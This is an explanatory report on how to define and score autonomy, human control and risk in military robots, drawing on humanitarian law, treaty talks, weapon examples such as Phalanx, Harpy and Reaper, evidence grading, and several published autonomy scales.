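# Scoring Autonomy, Human-Robot Interaction and Risk in Military Robots

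## Military robots, autonomy and the purpose of a score

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts on it for an armed force, with no person inside. Examples include bomb-disposal vehicles, supply trucks, armed aircraft and the automatic guns on warships. Engineers, safety officials, lawyers and diplomats have reasons to grade these robots on how much they do on their own, how well they and their operators work together, and how dangerous the result is. A score is any number or rank used for this grading. People disagree about much of the vocabulary used in scoring, beginning with the word "autonomous".

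### Automation, autonomy and the critical functions

In ordinary engineering use, an automated machine follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, while an autonomous one chooses its own course of action in situations that nobody specified beforehand. The British Ministry of Defence distinguishes the two by complex decision-making, of which it considers only autonomous systems capable. This distinction is hard to maintain because the software that chooses a course of action also follows rules, only many more of them. *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann et al., 2015), which presents an index of autonomy and military capability, treats autonomy as a matter of degree and calls the choice between "automatic" and "autonomous" obsolete. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026), a chapter on how soldiers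 and robots work together, reports that most of the literature now takes the same view.

If autonomy comes in degrees, an assessor can place a machine on an ordered scale. The machine's autonomy level is its position on that scale, based on how much of a stated task it does without a human. The task has to be stated because a machine can be autonomous at one task and not at another. An aircraft may fly its whole route unaided while a person controls every shot, and a gun bolted to a deck may fire by itself even though it never moves.

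In weapons, the relevant tasks are the critical functions of selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the laws of war, considers only these two functions when it defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under that definition, neither autonomous navigation nor the ability to lock on to a target that a person has already defined makes a weapon autonomous.

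The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is the main body negotiating on these weapons. In September 2025 its draft definition covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin by campaigners who follow the talks, described a week of argument over whether to add the word "identify". By December the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) had become "identify, select, and engage". The longer list narrows the definition, because a weapon must now do all three to fall under it. A state could argue that the definition excludes a system whose targets a human analyst identifies, even if the machine then chooses among them and fires.

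Three labels describe the role left to people. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack. These labels indicate whether a person can intervene, but not whether that person has the time or information to do it well. Dickow and colleagues expand these coarse labels into a ten-step scale. They regard the human in full control as an ideal type because most modern weapons contain enough assisting technology to reach at least the second step.

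### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. This definition is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited.

According to the ICRC, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. If they match, the weapon attacks. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

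An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an operator may watch such a weapon and be able to override it, but the weapon is still autonomous because it can work without the operator's input. Autonomous weapon systems therefore include weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop.

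The experts' group came closer to a common definition in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, its chair described the agreed paragraph as a "working characterization" based on what a system can do. The group declined proposals to make the characterization also depend on the purpose for which a system was designed. The chair said that personnel planning an attack have determined the group of targets if they themselves have picked out a particular enemy formation. If they have named only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still falls under the characterization.

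The term "autonomous weapon" has no universally accepted definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) stated that no internationally agreed definition existed, and Hepworth and colleagues still find no accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon. France has in the past reserved the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude almost every system now in service. Calling a robot "autonomous" therefore tells readers very little unless the assessor also gives the definition.

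### The rules a score is meant to serve

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to take every feasible step to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off a strike when circumstances change.

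An ordinary attacker applies these rules to a target he or she has chosen, but the user of an autonomous weapon system must apply them before the weapon has chosen its targets. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and that they can do so only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. According to Boulanin and colleagues, lawful use depends on people being able to reliably foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to the humans responsible.

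Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement this requires. On one reading that Boulanin and colleagues describe, an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires human evaluation and judgement. A score based on the first reading would credit the operator's role only to the extent that it reduces unlawful harm, and a sufficiently accurate machine could do without an operator. Under the second, a machine that never struck a wrong target could still fail. Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in existing law, so anyone who designs a score adopts one of these readings, whether or not they realise it.

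States also check weapons before they use them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, told the experts' group in September 2026 that each state should conduct such reviews according to its own obligations.

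The diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover subjects including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would join them, but in November 2026 the parties agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, without a mandate for a binding treaty, according to the Turkish news channel A News in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

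### Four people who want different numbers

Suppose an army is buying an armed ground robot to guard an airfield. At least four people could ask for a score, and one that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

The design engineer wants to know which functions to automate and whether a new control screen helps the operator. Hepworth and colleagues observe that engineers approach human control through practical matters such as interfaces, communication networks, shared awareness of the situation and cyber-security. A single total is of little use to the engineer because it hides which part needs fixing. The engineer needs a separate measurement for each function, precise enough to compare last month's version with this month's.

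A safety board decides whether the army may test or field the robot. It considers possible accidents, such as the robot firing on a returning patrol or continuing to move after the radio link fails. The board has to know how severe and how likely each accident would be for one configuration in one stated use. It treats the robot's ability to kill an intruder as an intended function, not a hazard.

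The legal reviewer must determine whether the law would prohibit the robot's use in some or all circumstances, and on what conditions the army may use it. Averaging scores is dangerous here because a high score on one feature can hide a failing that makes the robot unlawful. The law prohibits a weapon that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective, however good its control screen is. A reviewer can use a score as evidence on a particular point, such as how often the sensors mistake a farm vehicle for an armoured one, but cannot decide from the total whether the robot's use is lawful.

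Treaty negotiators have to draw a line through whole classes of weapons that rival governments will accept, often without the technical data. Dickow and colleagues wrote for these negotiators. They had to estimate many of their values because the true figures were classified or otherwise not public, and they left the threshold score for closer review or prohibition as a political decision. They define risk mainly as a combination of how little human control remains and how much military potential the system has, along with its possible effect on international stability. By that definition, a longer range raises the risk even when the weapon works perfectly, whereas a safety board might see the same range as an advantage because it keeps its own troops out of danger.

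Both uses of "risk" are legitimate. The trouble starts when a number computed for one purpose turns up in an argument about another.

### Phalanx, Harpy and Reaper

Three weapons already in service show how differently people and machines can divide the work.

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that defends a warship against missiles at short range. In automatic mode, its radar detects an approaching object, its computer checks the object's movement against set criteria, and the gun fires without waiting for approval. It works this way because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, too little time for a person to notice it, assess it and give an order. The crew decides beforehand when to switch to automatic mode and which settings to use. It then supervises and can stop the firing, which puts the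 human on the loop. Dickow and colleagues list Phalanx among the weapons that have tracked and even engaged targets independently of human input for decades.

Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1990s to destroy radars. A crew launches it from a ground vehicle or a ship, and when it detects radar emissions, it dives into the emitter and explodes. Dickow and colleagues give it a range of 500 kilometres, a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour and a 32-kilogram warhead, and they describe it as "fire-and-forget". People choose the area and the moment of launch but have no role after that, so the human is out of the loop. At top speed Harpy needs about two hours and forty minutes to cover its full range, and the crew's judgement about who and what is near the radar has to remain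 correct throughout. Harpy is unusual in this respect, since the ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapon systems have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. It also fits the chair's second case, because the crew names a category, radars that are transmitting, and the munition finds the individual target.

The MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft made by the American company General Atomics that first flew in 2001. According to Dickow and colleagues, it can stay in the air for 30 hours and travel 3,065 kilometres, and its standard load is four Hellfire missiles and two smaller missiles or guided bombs. It is mainly used to support troops on the ground and for targeted killing. A crew at a distant control station flies it over a data link, studies the video, chooses the target and releases the weapon, so a human is in the loop for every attack. Software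 helps keep the aircraft on course, but the crew performs the critical functions, so the Reaper in this ordinary use is not an autonomous weapon system.

### Autonomy, control and harm

A weapon's autonomy level cannot stand in for an estimate of the harm it could do. The Reaper is the least autonomous of the three weapons, but it could probably do the most harm to people on the ground. It carries several weapons, stays airborne for more than a day and often operates where fighters and civilians live side by side. Harpy carries one modest warhead, and Phalanx fires at missiles close to its own ship. This comparison is a judgement based on payload and setting, not on casualty counts.

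Expected harm also depends on the kind of target, so two weapons with the same autonomy level can differ widely in the harm they are likely to cause. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, with objects that are military only through their present use. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. Missiles and military radars remain military, so Phalanx and Harpy are less likely to hit a protected object than an equally autonomous weapon that targets vehicles.

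Human control is a separate concept, meaning people's ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. They exercise it through the weapon's design, limits on its use and supervision. Phalanx and Harpy both select their own targets, but a crew can stop Phalanx and not Harpy. Any control people have over Harpy comes from its narrow target profile and their choice of where and when to use it.

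Hepworth and colleagues argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who manage every detail. They propose that commanders direct robots largely as they direct subordinates, by setting the intent and the acceptable risk without dictating how the task is carried out. If they are right, a highly autonomous machine can still be under firm human direction. The argument is weakest where a commander cannot foresee what the machine will strike, because the commander may then have authority over the weapon without being able to limit it.

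Human control can also weaken while the autonomy level stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people who rely too heavily on decision support systems, software that filters information and may recommend targets, can become passive approvers of its recommendations. A Reaper crew that worked from such recommendations would still choose and release every weapon. The human would formally remain in the loop and the aircraft's autonomy level would be unchanged, even if the crew had stopped checking the targets.

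## Deciding what is scored and on what evidence

A Reaper drone may carry missiles or only cameras, and it may fly over open sea or a crowded town. Its crew may find the targets themselves or take them from recommendation software. A score that fits one of these arrangements may be wrong for another, so the assessor has to settle exactly what the score describes and how good the evidence for it is.

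### Platform or function

The first choice is whether to score the whole machine or each thing it does. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls it imprecise and potentially misleading to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon. Autonomy serves different purposes in different weapons, and the division of work between operator and machine can change even within one mission. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) also recommends assessing individual capabilities. It argues that designers can add autonomous capabilities to virtually any weapon, so autonomous weapons are not a class in the way that chemical weapons or anti-aircraft missiles are.

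An armed ground robot guarding an airfield might drive its patrol route alone, steer around parked vehicles and alert its operator when its infrared camera picks up a moving person. The operator studies the picture, decides whether the person is an intruder and gives any command to fire. If the army calls this robot "autonomous", a diplomat will assume that it shoots people on its own. A safety board told that it is "remote-controlled" may overlook the fact that nobody is steering when a mechanic steps into the road. "Semi-autonomous" is no better, because it could equally describe a fixed gun that picks its own targets.

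| Function | Patrol robot | Fixed gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Machine | None |
| Detecting a possible target | Machine | Machine |
| Selecting the target | Operator | Machine |
| Applying force | Operator | Machine |

The patrol robot is much more typical. Of the 336 mobile systems in the SIPRI dataset, 277 could steer themselves in some way, while only 49 of all 381 systems could attack a target without a person's direct involvement. A label based on navigation would therefore cover many machines that cannot choose a target.

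Conn and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in scoring by function, which is that functions affect one another and an error in one can spread. If an enemy jams the patrol robot's satellite positioning, the robot may stray outside the fence, and the operator, who expects to see only intruders, may fire on a farmer. Dickow and colleagues have another reason to score the whole weapon, because their idea of risk covers military potential as well as human control. Both points are sound, but neither requires a single label. The assessor can score each function first, then examine how the functions work together in one stated configuration, and keep the separate entries visible to readers.

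### Mode, payload, surroundings and numbers

Boulanin and Verbruggen found that many weapons, like Phalanx, have an automatic mode that their crews reserve for the fastest attacks. An assessor could score the most autonomous mode the machine has or the most autonomous mode its users' rules allow. A treaty negotiator will probably want the machine's most autonomous mode scored, because a government can change its rules quickly, while a safety board needs a score for the mode the army will use. Scores can't be compared fairly if they mix the two approaches. Dickow and colleagues, for example, scored Phalanx as a gun that engages on its own but Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle with an "autonomous mode", as a remotely operated machine.

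Payload matters for the same reason. Dickow and colleagues assumed that each system carried its standard weapons and noted that an assessor could substitute the load for a particular mission. CARACaS, a US Navy control module, can turn almost any boat into an unmanned one, but it supplies only command, control and sensing. To score it, they had to imagine it aboard a fast inflatable boat with a machine gun. The same software on a missile boat would need a different score.

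A function's performance can depend on the surroundings. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the software that matches sensor readings to a target profile works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but makes significantly more false detections in worse weather or cluttered scenes. Most of the self-driving ground systems they examined could navigate only in areas known in advance and not subject to major changes, so a robot that patrols a fenced airfield well may fail to navigate a shelled road.

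Finally, the assessor must say how many robots the score covers. Dickow and colleagues scored a swarm of boats higher than a single boat because they assumed that the boats would coordinate among themselves with less human control and that each could attack its own target. They drew these assumptions from the general idea of a swarm and did not measure the effects on CARACaS. A real assessment would have to establish how many boats one operator supervises and whether the boats distribute targets among themselves.

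### Grading the evidence

To fill in the table's line on who selects the target, the assessor could consult an operator's manual or design document, which describes what the function is supposed to do and which controls the operator has. However, the document may describe an older version of the robot, and armies often keep such documents secret.

Test results show how often a function works, but they mean little without the test conditions. Boulanin and Verbruggen give a reported accuracy of 94 per cent for RedOWL, a sensor the PackBot ground robot uses to locate snipers and mortars. To use that figure, an assessor would need to know what counted as an accurate result, at what range the sensor was tested, and how much background noise there was.

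Observed use proves that a weapon works outside the laboratory, but it is poor evidence of who or what made the decisions. A video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether a person or the software chose the lorry. Wreckage can reveal a camera and a processor, but hardware alone shows only what the machine might be able to do, not what its users let it do. Investigators who recover the software may learn more.

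Manufacturers' claims are easy to find but hard to use as evidence, because a company has reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics. Campaigners and governments have interests too. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) observe that it is often unclear what autonomous weapons can do, and that people fill the gap with imagination.

Researchers have several ways to limit this problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find at least three independent sources for every system and colour-coded the information by reliability. For *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a survey of increasingly autonomous weapons, the Dutch peace organisation PAX hired an outside firm, Armament Research Services, to review the technical basis. Both methods still require researchers to trace each claim to its origin, because three articles that repeat one press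 release amount to one source.

A usable evidence file can be quite simple. Beside each entry the assessor writes the source, its date, the version of the weapon it describes and any interest the source has in the answer. The entry then receives one of five grades:

- "Documented" means that a technical paper or test covers this version.
- "Corroborated" means that independent sources agree.
- "Claimed" means that the entry rests on an interested party or a second-hand account.
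- "Assumed" means that the assessor inferred it.
- "Unknown" means that nobody has supplied an answer, and the assessor has not guessed one.

### Guardium, advertised and assumed

Guardium shows why the last two grades are useful. G-NIUS, a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit Systems, built the vehicle, and the Israeli army put it into service in 2008. It can reach 80 kilometres an hour, drive for up to 103 hours without a break and carry lethal or non-lethal weapons. G-NIUS advertised it as a "fully-autonomous unmanned ground vehicle for complex combat missions".

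Dickow and colleagues did not accept the description of Guardium. As far as they could tell, "autonomous mode" mainly meant that the vehicle could drive along pre-programmed routes. They had no further details of its autonomous functions, so they assumed these were very limited. They also assumed that an operator controlled the vehicle remotely and that it could not identify, select, prioritise or engage targets without direct human control. Guardium therefore received about 41 per cent of the maximum score, below the 50 per cent at which they suggested a closer look.

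The advertisement and the assessment may be compatible. "Fully autonomous" could describe the driving, while the assumption about human control concerns the weapons. Even for the driving, the term may be generous, since Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most systems with "autonomous navigation" only follow a series of coordinates that a person has entered.

Dickow and colleagues were sensibly sceptical of an advertisement and stated their assumptions openly, but they gave missing information a low value, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell that value from a measured one. The rule also rewards secrecy, because a manufacturer that reveals nothing about its targeting software gets a lower score than one that describes it. Reporting a range would be more honest. The assessor could calculate the score with the lowest and highest plausible values for human control, and report both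 results until a manual or test is available.

### What the public datasets counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled the larger of two public attempts to record autonomy across many weapons. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 had unclear status. Development was complete for 225 of the systems. They coded autonomous functions in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, the ability to work with other systems, and health management (a machine's monitoring of its own condition). They drew on industry guides, company websites, press reports, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos.

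At least 154 systems used autonomy for some part of targeting, and the breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Role of the targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Aids an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Aids an operator, but may also attack by itself (unclear) | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets from an unarmed system | 24 |

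A year of professional research did not establish whether 31 of the systems, a fifth of the group, could attack by themselves, which is the most important fact for scoring an autonomous weapon.

Most of the 49 systems that could attack by themselves defended ships, ground installations and vehicles against incoming projectiles. Loitering weapons such as Harpy were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons with software for recognising humans, and they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

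Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and the University of Oxford, asked the narrower question of what weapons already in service can do. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff used public information to code the deployed systems of major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France). Conn gives 284 systems and about 20 variables. The project slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), give 256 systems "to date" and list 15 key variables. The counts probably differ because the dataset was still changing, so anyone who cites a total should name the version.

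Roff coded 14 of the 15 variables as present or absent and scored the other, fire control, from 0 to 4. She combined them into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1.0. Self-mobility covers movement, navigation, homing and persistence. Self-direction deals mostly with identifying, ranking and acquiring targets. Self-determination covers the decision to engage, automatic sharing of communications, setting goals, changing goals and learning. Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination capabilities. Roff saw a trend toward better communications and target identification more than toward new hardware.

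Her separate indices avoid the problem with a single label, since the patrol robot would score well on mobility without appearing to choose its targets. But the third index adds the decision to attack to variables such as data sharing and learning. If its five variables had equal weight, a gun that decided to fire by itself but did none of the other four things would score only 0.2, even though that one variable might matter more to a lawyer than the other four combined.

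An assessor cannot add the two datasets together because SIPRI included unarmed machines and projects in development, Roff coded only deployed weapons, and some weapons may appear in both. SIPRI also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes because mapping them would have required a separate study.

Both collections are now old. SIPRI concentrated on 12 arms-producing countries, which did not include Turkey. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports a greater presence of producers from Turkey, China, Russia and Eastern Europe, and says that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry is adding autonomous functions. It gives newer information about who makes these weapons, but no new count of what they can do. The 2017 numbers are best read as a minimum for that year, not as an estimate for 2026. Conn and colleagues propose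 a public database that would list each capability with its intended uses, programming techniques and known risks, and a longer, probably confidential record for each system.

### An evidence file for a terminal-guidance drone

In a drone with automatic terminal guidance, software steers the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit its target after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. The war in Ukraine has made this kind of weapon important, but general reports about it leave an assessor with very little to score. Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) relays a New York Times report from July 2024 that cheap, widely available components had allowed local start-ups to develop drones that "autonomously track and attack targets". The passage names no model. A file for one such drone, with that report as its only source, would look like this:

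| Question | What the report supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Are such drones in use? | Companies are developing and deploying autonomous weapons in the war | Claimed |
| Can software complete the attack? | The drones track and attack autonomously | Claimed |
| Who selects the target? | No answer | Unknown |
| What happens if the drone loses its target? | No answer | Unknown |
| Can the operator call off the attack? | No answer | Unknown |
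| Which model, software, sensor and warhead? | No answer | Unknown |

The drone's classification depends on the third line, and the word "autonomously" doesn't give enough information to fill it in. If the operator marks a particular vehicle on the video screen and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition. If the operator sends the drone towards a road and the software attacks the first vehicle that matches a stored profile, the machine has selected the target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon system.

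Target selection can also be split between the operator and the software. If an operator marks a vehicle and smoke then hides it, the software may lock on to a similar vehicle nearby. The advertised function would still be terminal guidance, and the operator might never learn about the switch.

Footage of successful strikes is not enough to determine which of these is true. The assessor would need the control screen or manual for the version in use, flight logs that show what the operator marked and what the drone hit, and a test in which someone hides the target. The file contains nothing from 2025 or 2026 and does not identify a drone, so it cannot support a score for any model now in service. The right entry for target selection is therefore "unknown".

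### When an assessment expires

An assessor who did obtain the manual and the logs would be describing only one version of the drone, and later changes could make the score wrong. A software update could let the drone search for vehicles by itself without changing its appearance. New sensors can alter what it detects, and commanders can permit a mode they previously forbade.

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) compares the rules of this kind that states already have for legal reviews of weapons. Australia reviews a weapon again after adaptations and modifications, and Britain does so after any change in a system's use or capability. The US directive requires a new review for variants of already approved autonomous weapons if the algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that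 the earlier approval no longer fits. Including countermeasures is useful because an enemy can make an assessment obsolete without any change to the weapon.

It is hard to identify when software has changed. A system that continues to learn in service may alter a little every day, and some lawyers fear that its review becomes invalid as soon as the army uses it. Kwik thinks this worry is often overstated, since adjusting individual values inside a neural network does not fundamentally change its behaviour. But he agrees that it remains unclear when small changes call for a new review.

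His more original argument concerns weapons that have not changed. In a hypothetical case, drones kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses the recognition software. The flaw was there from the start, but careful testing missed it. Most rules for repeat reviews would not apply, because people had learned something new about the drones but nobody had modified them. Belgium's rules come closer to covering such a case, since they require a new evaluation when relevant information appears after the review.

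Kwik proposes that armies treat every review as provisional, collect data from deployments and revise their findings without delay. He concedes that existing law probably does not require this after a weapon is adopted and that the monitoring would burden poorer states. One could also reasonably object that no army reopens the approval of a rocket after one freak malfunction. Whether to reopen a review depends on whether the failure is likely to recur. A flaw that every copy of the software shares will probably reappear wherever people wear the same clothes, so restricting where the drone may fly could be enough, without withdrawing it everywhere.

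The same triggers would work for scores. The assessor should reopen a file after a change to the software, sensors, payload, target set, operating area or rules of use, after the enemy adopts a new countermeasure, and after any incident that contradicts an entry. If the functions were scored separately, the assessor can recheck only those the change could affect. A larger warhead doesn't affect the entry on target selection, but a new camera puts detection and selection in doubt and may affect navigation too. For small, frequent software updates, the assessor can rerun a fixed set of tests and order a full reassessment if the results change. Until that work is finished, the existing score applies only to the old version.

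## Assigning an autonomy level

Once the evidence file is ready, the assessor can place each function on a scale. Many scales exist, and the defence website War on the Rocks notes that their levels rarely agree. Much of the disagreement arises because the scales were designed for different purposes. A scale for planning aircraft research measures different things from one for deciding which weapons are acceptable, and an assessor who borrows a scale also adopts its purpose.

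### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects with mechanical arms. They needed a way to describe how an operator and a computer share a decision, and they listed ten possibilities:

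1. The human does the whole job and uses the computer only to carry it out.
2. The computer sets out options.
3. The computer sets out options and suggests one, which the human may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and warns the human in plenty of time to stop it.
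7. The computer does the whole job, then always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

To score a weapon on the scale, the assessor picks one decision, such as whether to fire at an object the sensors have found. The manual or a trial should show who produces the options, who chooses between them, and whether the operator learns of the choice before or after the machine acts on it.

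The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons. If the operator is distracted or unsure, a level 5 system does not attack, but a level 6 system does. At level 7 the operator cannot object beforehand. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards, which is useful for supervising a robot arm on the seabed but makes little difference to people hit by a missile.

An assessor should also state which version of the scale was used. A version published in 2000 describes level 6 as a "restricted time to veto" and drops the original requirement that the time be plentiful, so a gun that gives its operator two seconds to object fits only the later version. Level 7 on this scale also has no fixed equivalent on the ten-step scale of human control that Dickow and colleagues use in MARA.

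Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions

The ten levels describe a single decision, but a machine does other work before and after it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They divided a system's work into four functions and rated each from low to high:

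- Information acquisition is sensing the surroundings. An operator may point a camera by hand, or the sensors may scan by themselves and hide whatever the software considers irrelevant.
- Information analysis is working out what the readings mean, for example by predicting an object's path or combining several readings into one threat value.
- Decision selection is choosing what to do. The ten levels fit here.
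- Action implementation is carrying out the choice, by hand or by machine.

The result is a profile of four ratings. The airfield patrol robot might score high on acquisition but low on analysis and decision.

Acquisition is the hardest of the four to check. An assessor who watches the operator can see what appears on the screen, but not what the software removed beforehand. Even if a filter discards half the objects in view, the decision function still gets a low autonomy rating, because the operator chooses freely among the other half. The assessor therefore needs the raw sensor data as well as the screen.

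Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. Under their model, designers should therefore consider the effects on the operator's workload, awareness and skill before choosing a level. This makes the model more useful for comparing two control stations than for setting a legal limit, since it specifies no maximum level of autonomy for a weapon.

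Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly divide a weapon system into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. They describe the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun as autonomous in targeting, because it has motion detectors, but not in the other three functions. In precision-guided munitions, people do the targeting, while mobility, triggering and sometimes navigation are autonomous.

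### The Air Force Research Laboratory's eleven levels

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) built its scale for unmanned aircraft. Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, presented it in 2002. In simplified form, its levels are:

| Level | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fly under a remote pilot's control |
| 1 | Carry out a plan loaded before take-off |
| 2 | Switch to another stored or uploaded plan |
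| 3 | Respond to faults and events in flight, for example by turning back |
| 4 | Replan its own route after a fault or event |
| 5 | Coordinate with other aircraft on a plan that people assign |
| 6 | Cooperate with other aircraft towards a goal that people assign |
| 7 | Pursue tactical goals with light supervision, using its knowledge of the battle |
| 8 | Pursue strategic goals with light supervision |
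| 9 | Pursue strategic goals in a swarm without supervision |
| 10 | Operate with almost no guidance |

The full scale describes each level under four headings: observe, orient, decide and act. These are the stages of the OODA loop, a decision-making model popular in the armed forces. The assessor has to find out what plan the aircraft carries, who changes it when an engine fails or a storm blocks the route, and whether a group of aircraft can divide up tasks without help.

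The scale helps research managers describe what an aircraft can do now and choose which ability to fund next. It isn't designed to show who approves an attack, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean less human control. Six drones that divide search areas among themselves could reach level 6 even if a person had to authorise every shot, while a lone munition that picked its own target on a preplanned flight would stay at level 1.

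### ALFUS and its three axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought government agencies together in 2003 to agree on a common language for specifying and evaluating unmanned systems. The result, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), starts from the idea that a robot's independence means little until the assessor says what the robot is doing and where. It has three axes:

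- Mission complexity depends on how many subtasks the mission has, how they depend on each other, how much the robot must know and how closely it must work with others.
- Environmental difficulty depends on terrain, weather, moving objects, communications and threats, including decoys.
- Human independence depends on how often and for how long people must step in, how much work this takes, and how many people each robot needs.

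The assessor breaks the mission into tasks, scores each task on the three axes and combines the results. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone would score high on independence and low on environment. Most armies would prefer a robot that can cross a shelled street but asks for help twice, which would score somewhat lower on independence and much higher on environment.

Firlej and Taeihagh draw a similar set of factors from the literature: how often the machine needs its operator, how well it works in uncertain surroundings, and how well it responds to the operational decisions a mission requires.

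ALFUS requires far more evidence than the other scales, much of it from trials. It also has a weakness when applied to weapons, because it can give a high independence score both to a robot that rarely needs help and to one that nobody can reach once it has left. The two cases may look much the same to an engineer but are very different to a lawyer.

ALFUS has a simplified version that gives a single level from 0 to 10. It is easier to use in a briefing, but it loses the framework's main advantage, which is keeping the axes separate.

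### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, adapted the ten levels to weapons. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation of which Sharkey is a co-author, use his scale to ask how much control the law requires. They attach a judgement to each level:

| Level | Who does what | Judgement |
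|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before every attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human has time to reject all of them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | The least control they would allow |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable, with one exception |

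The exception covers defensive systems that intercept incoming munitions when there is no time for a person to act.

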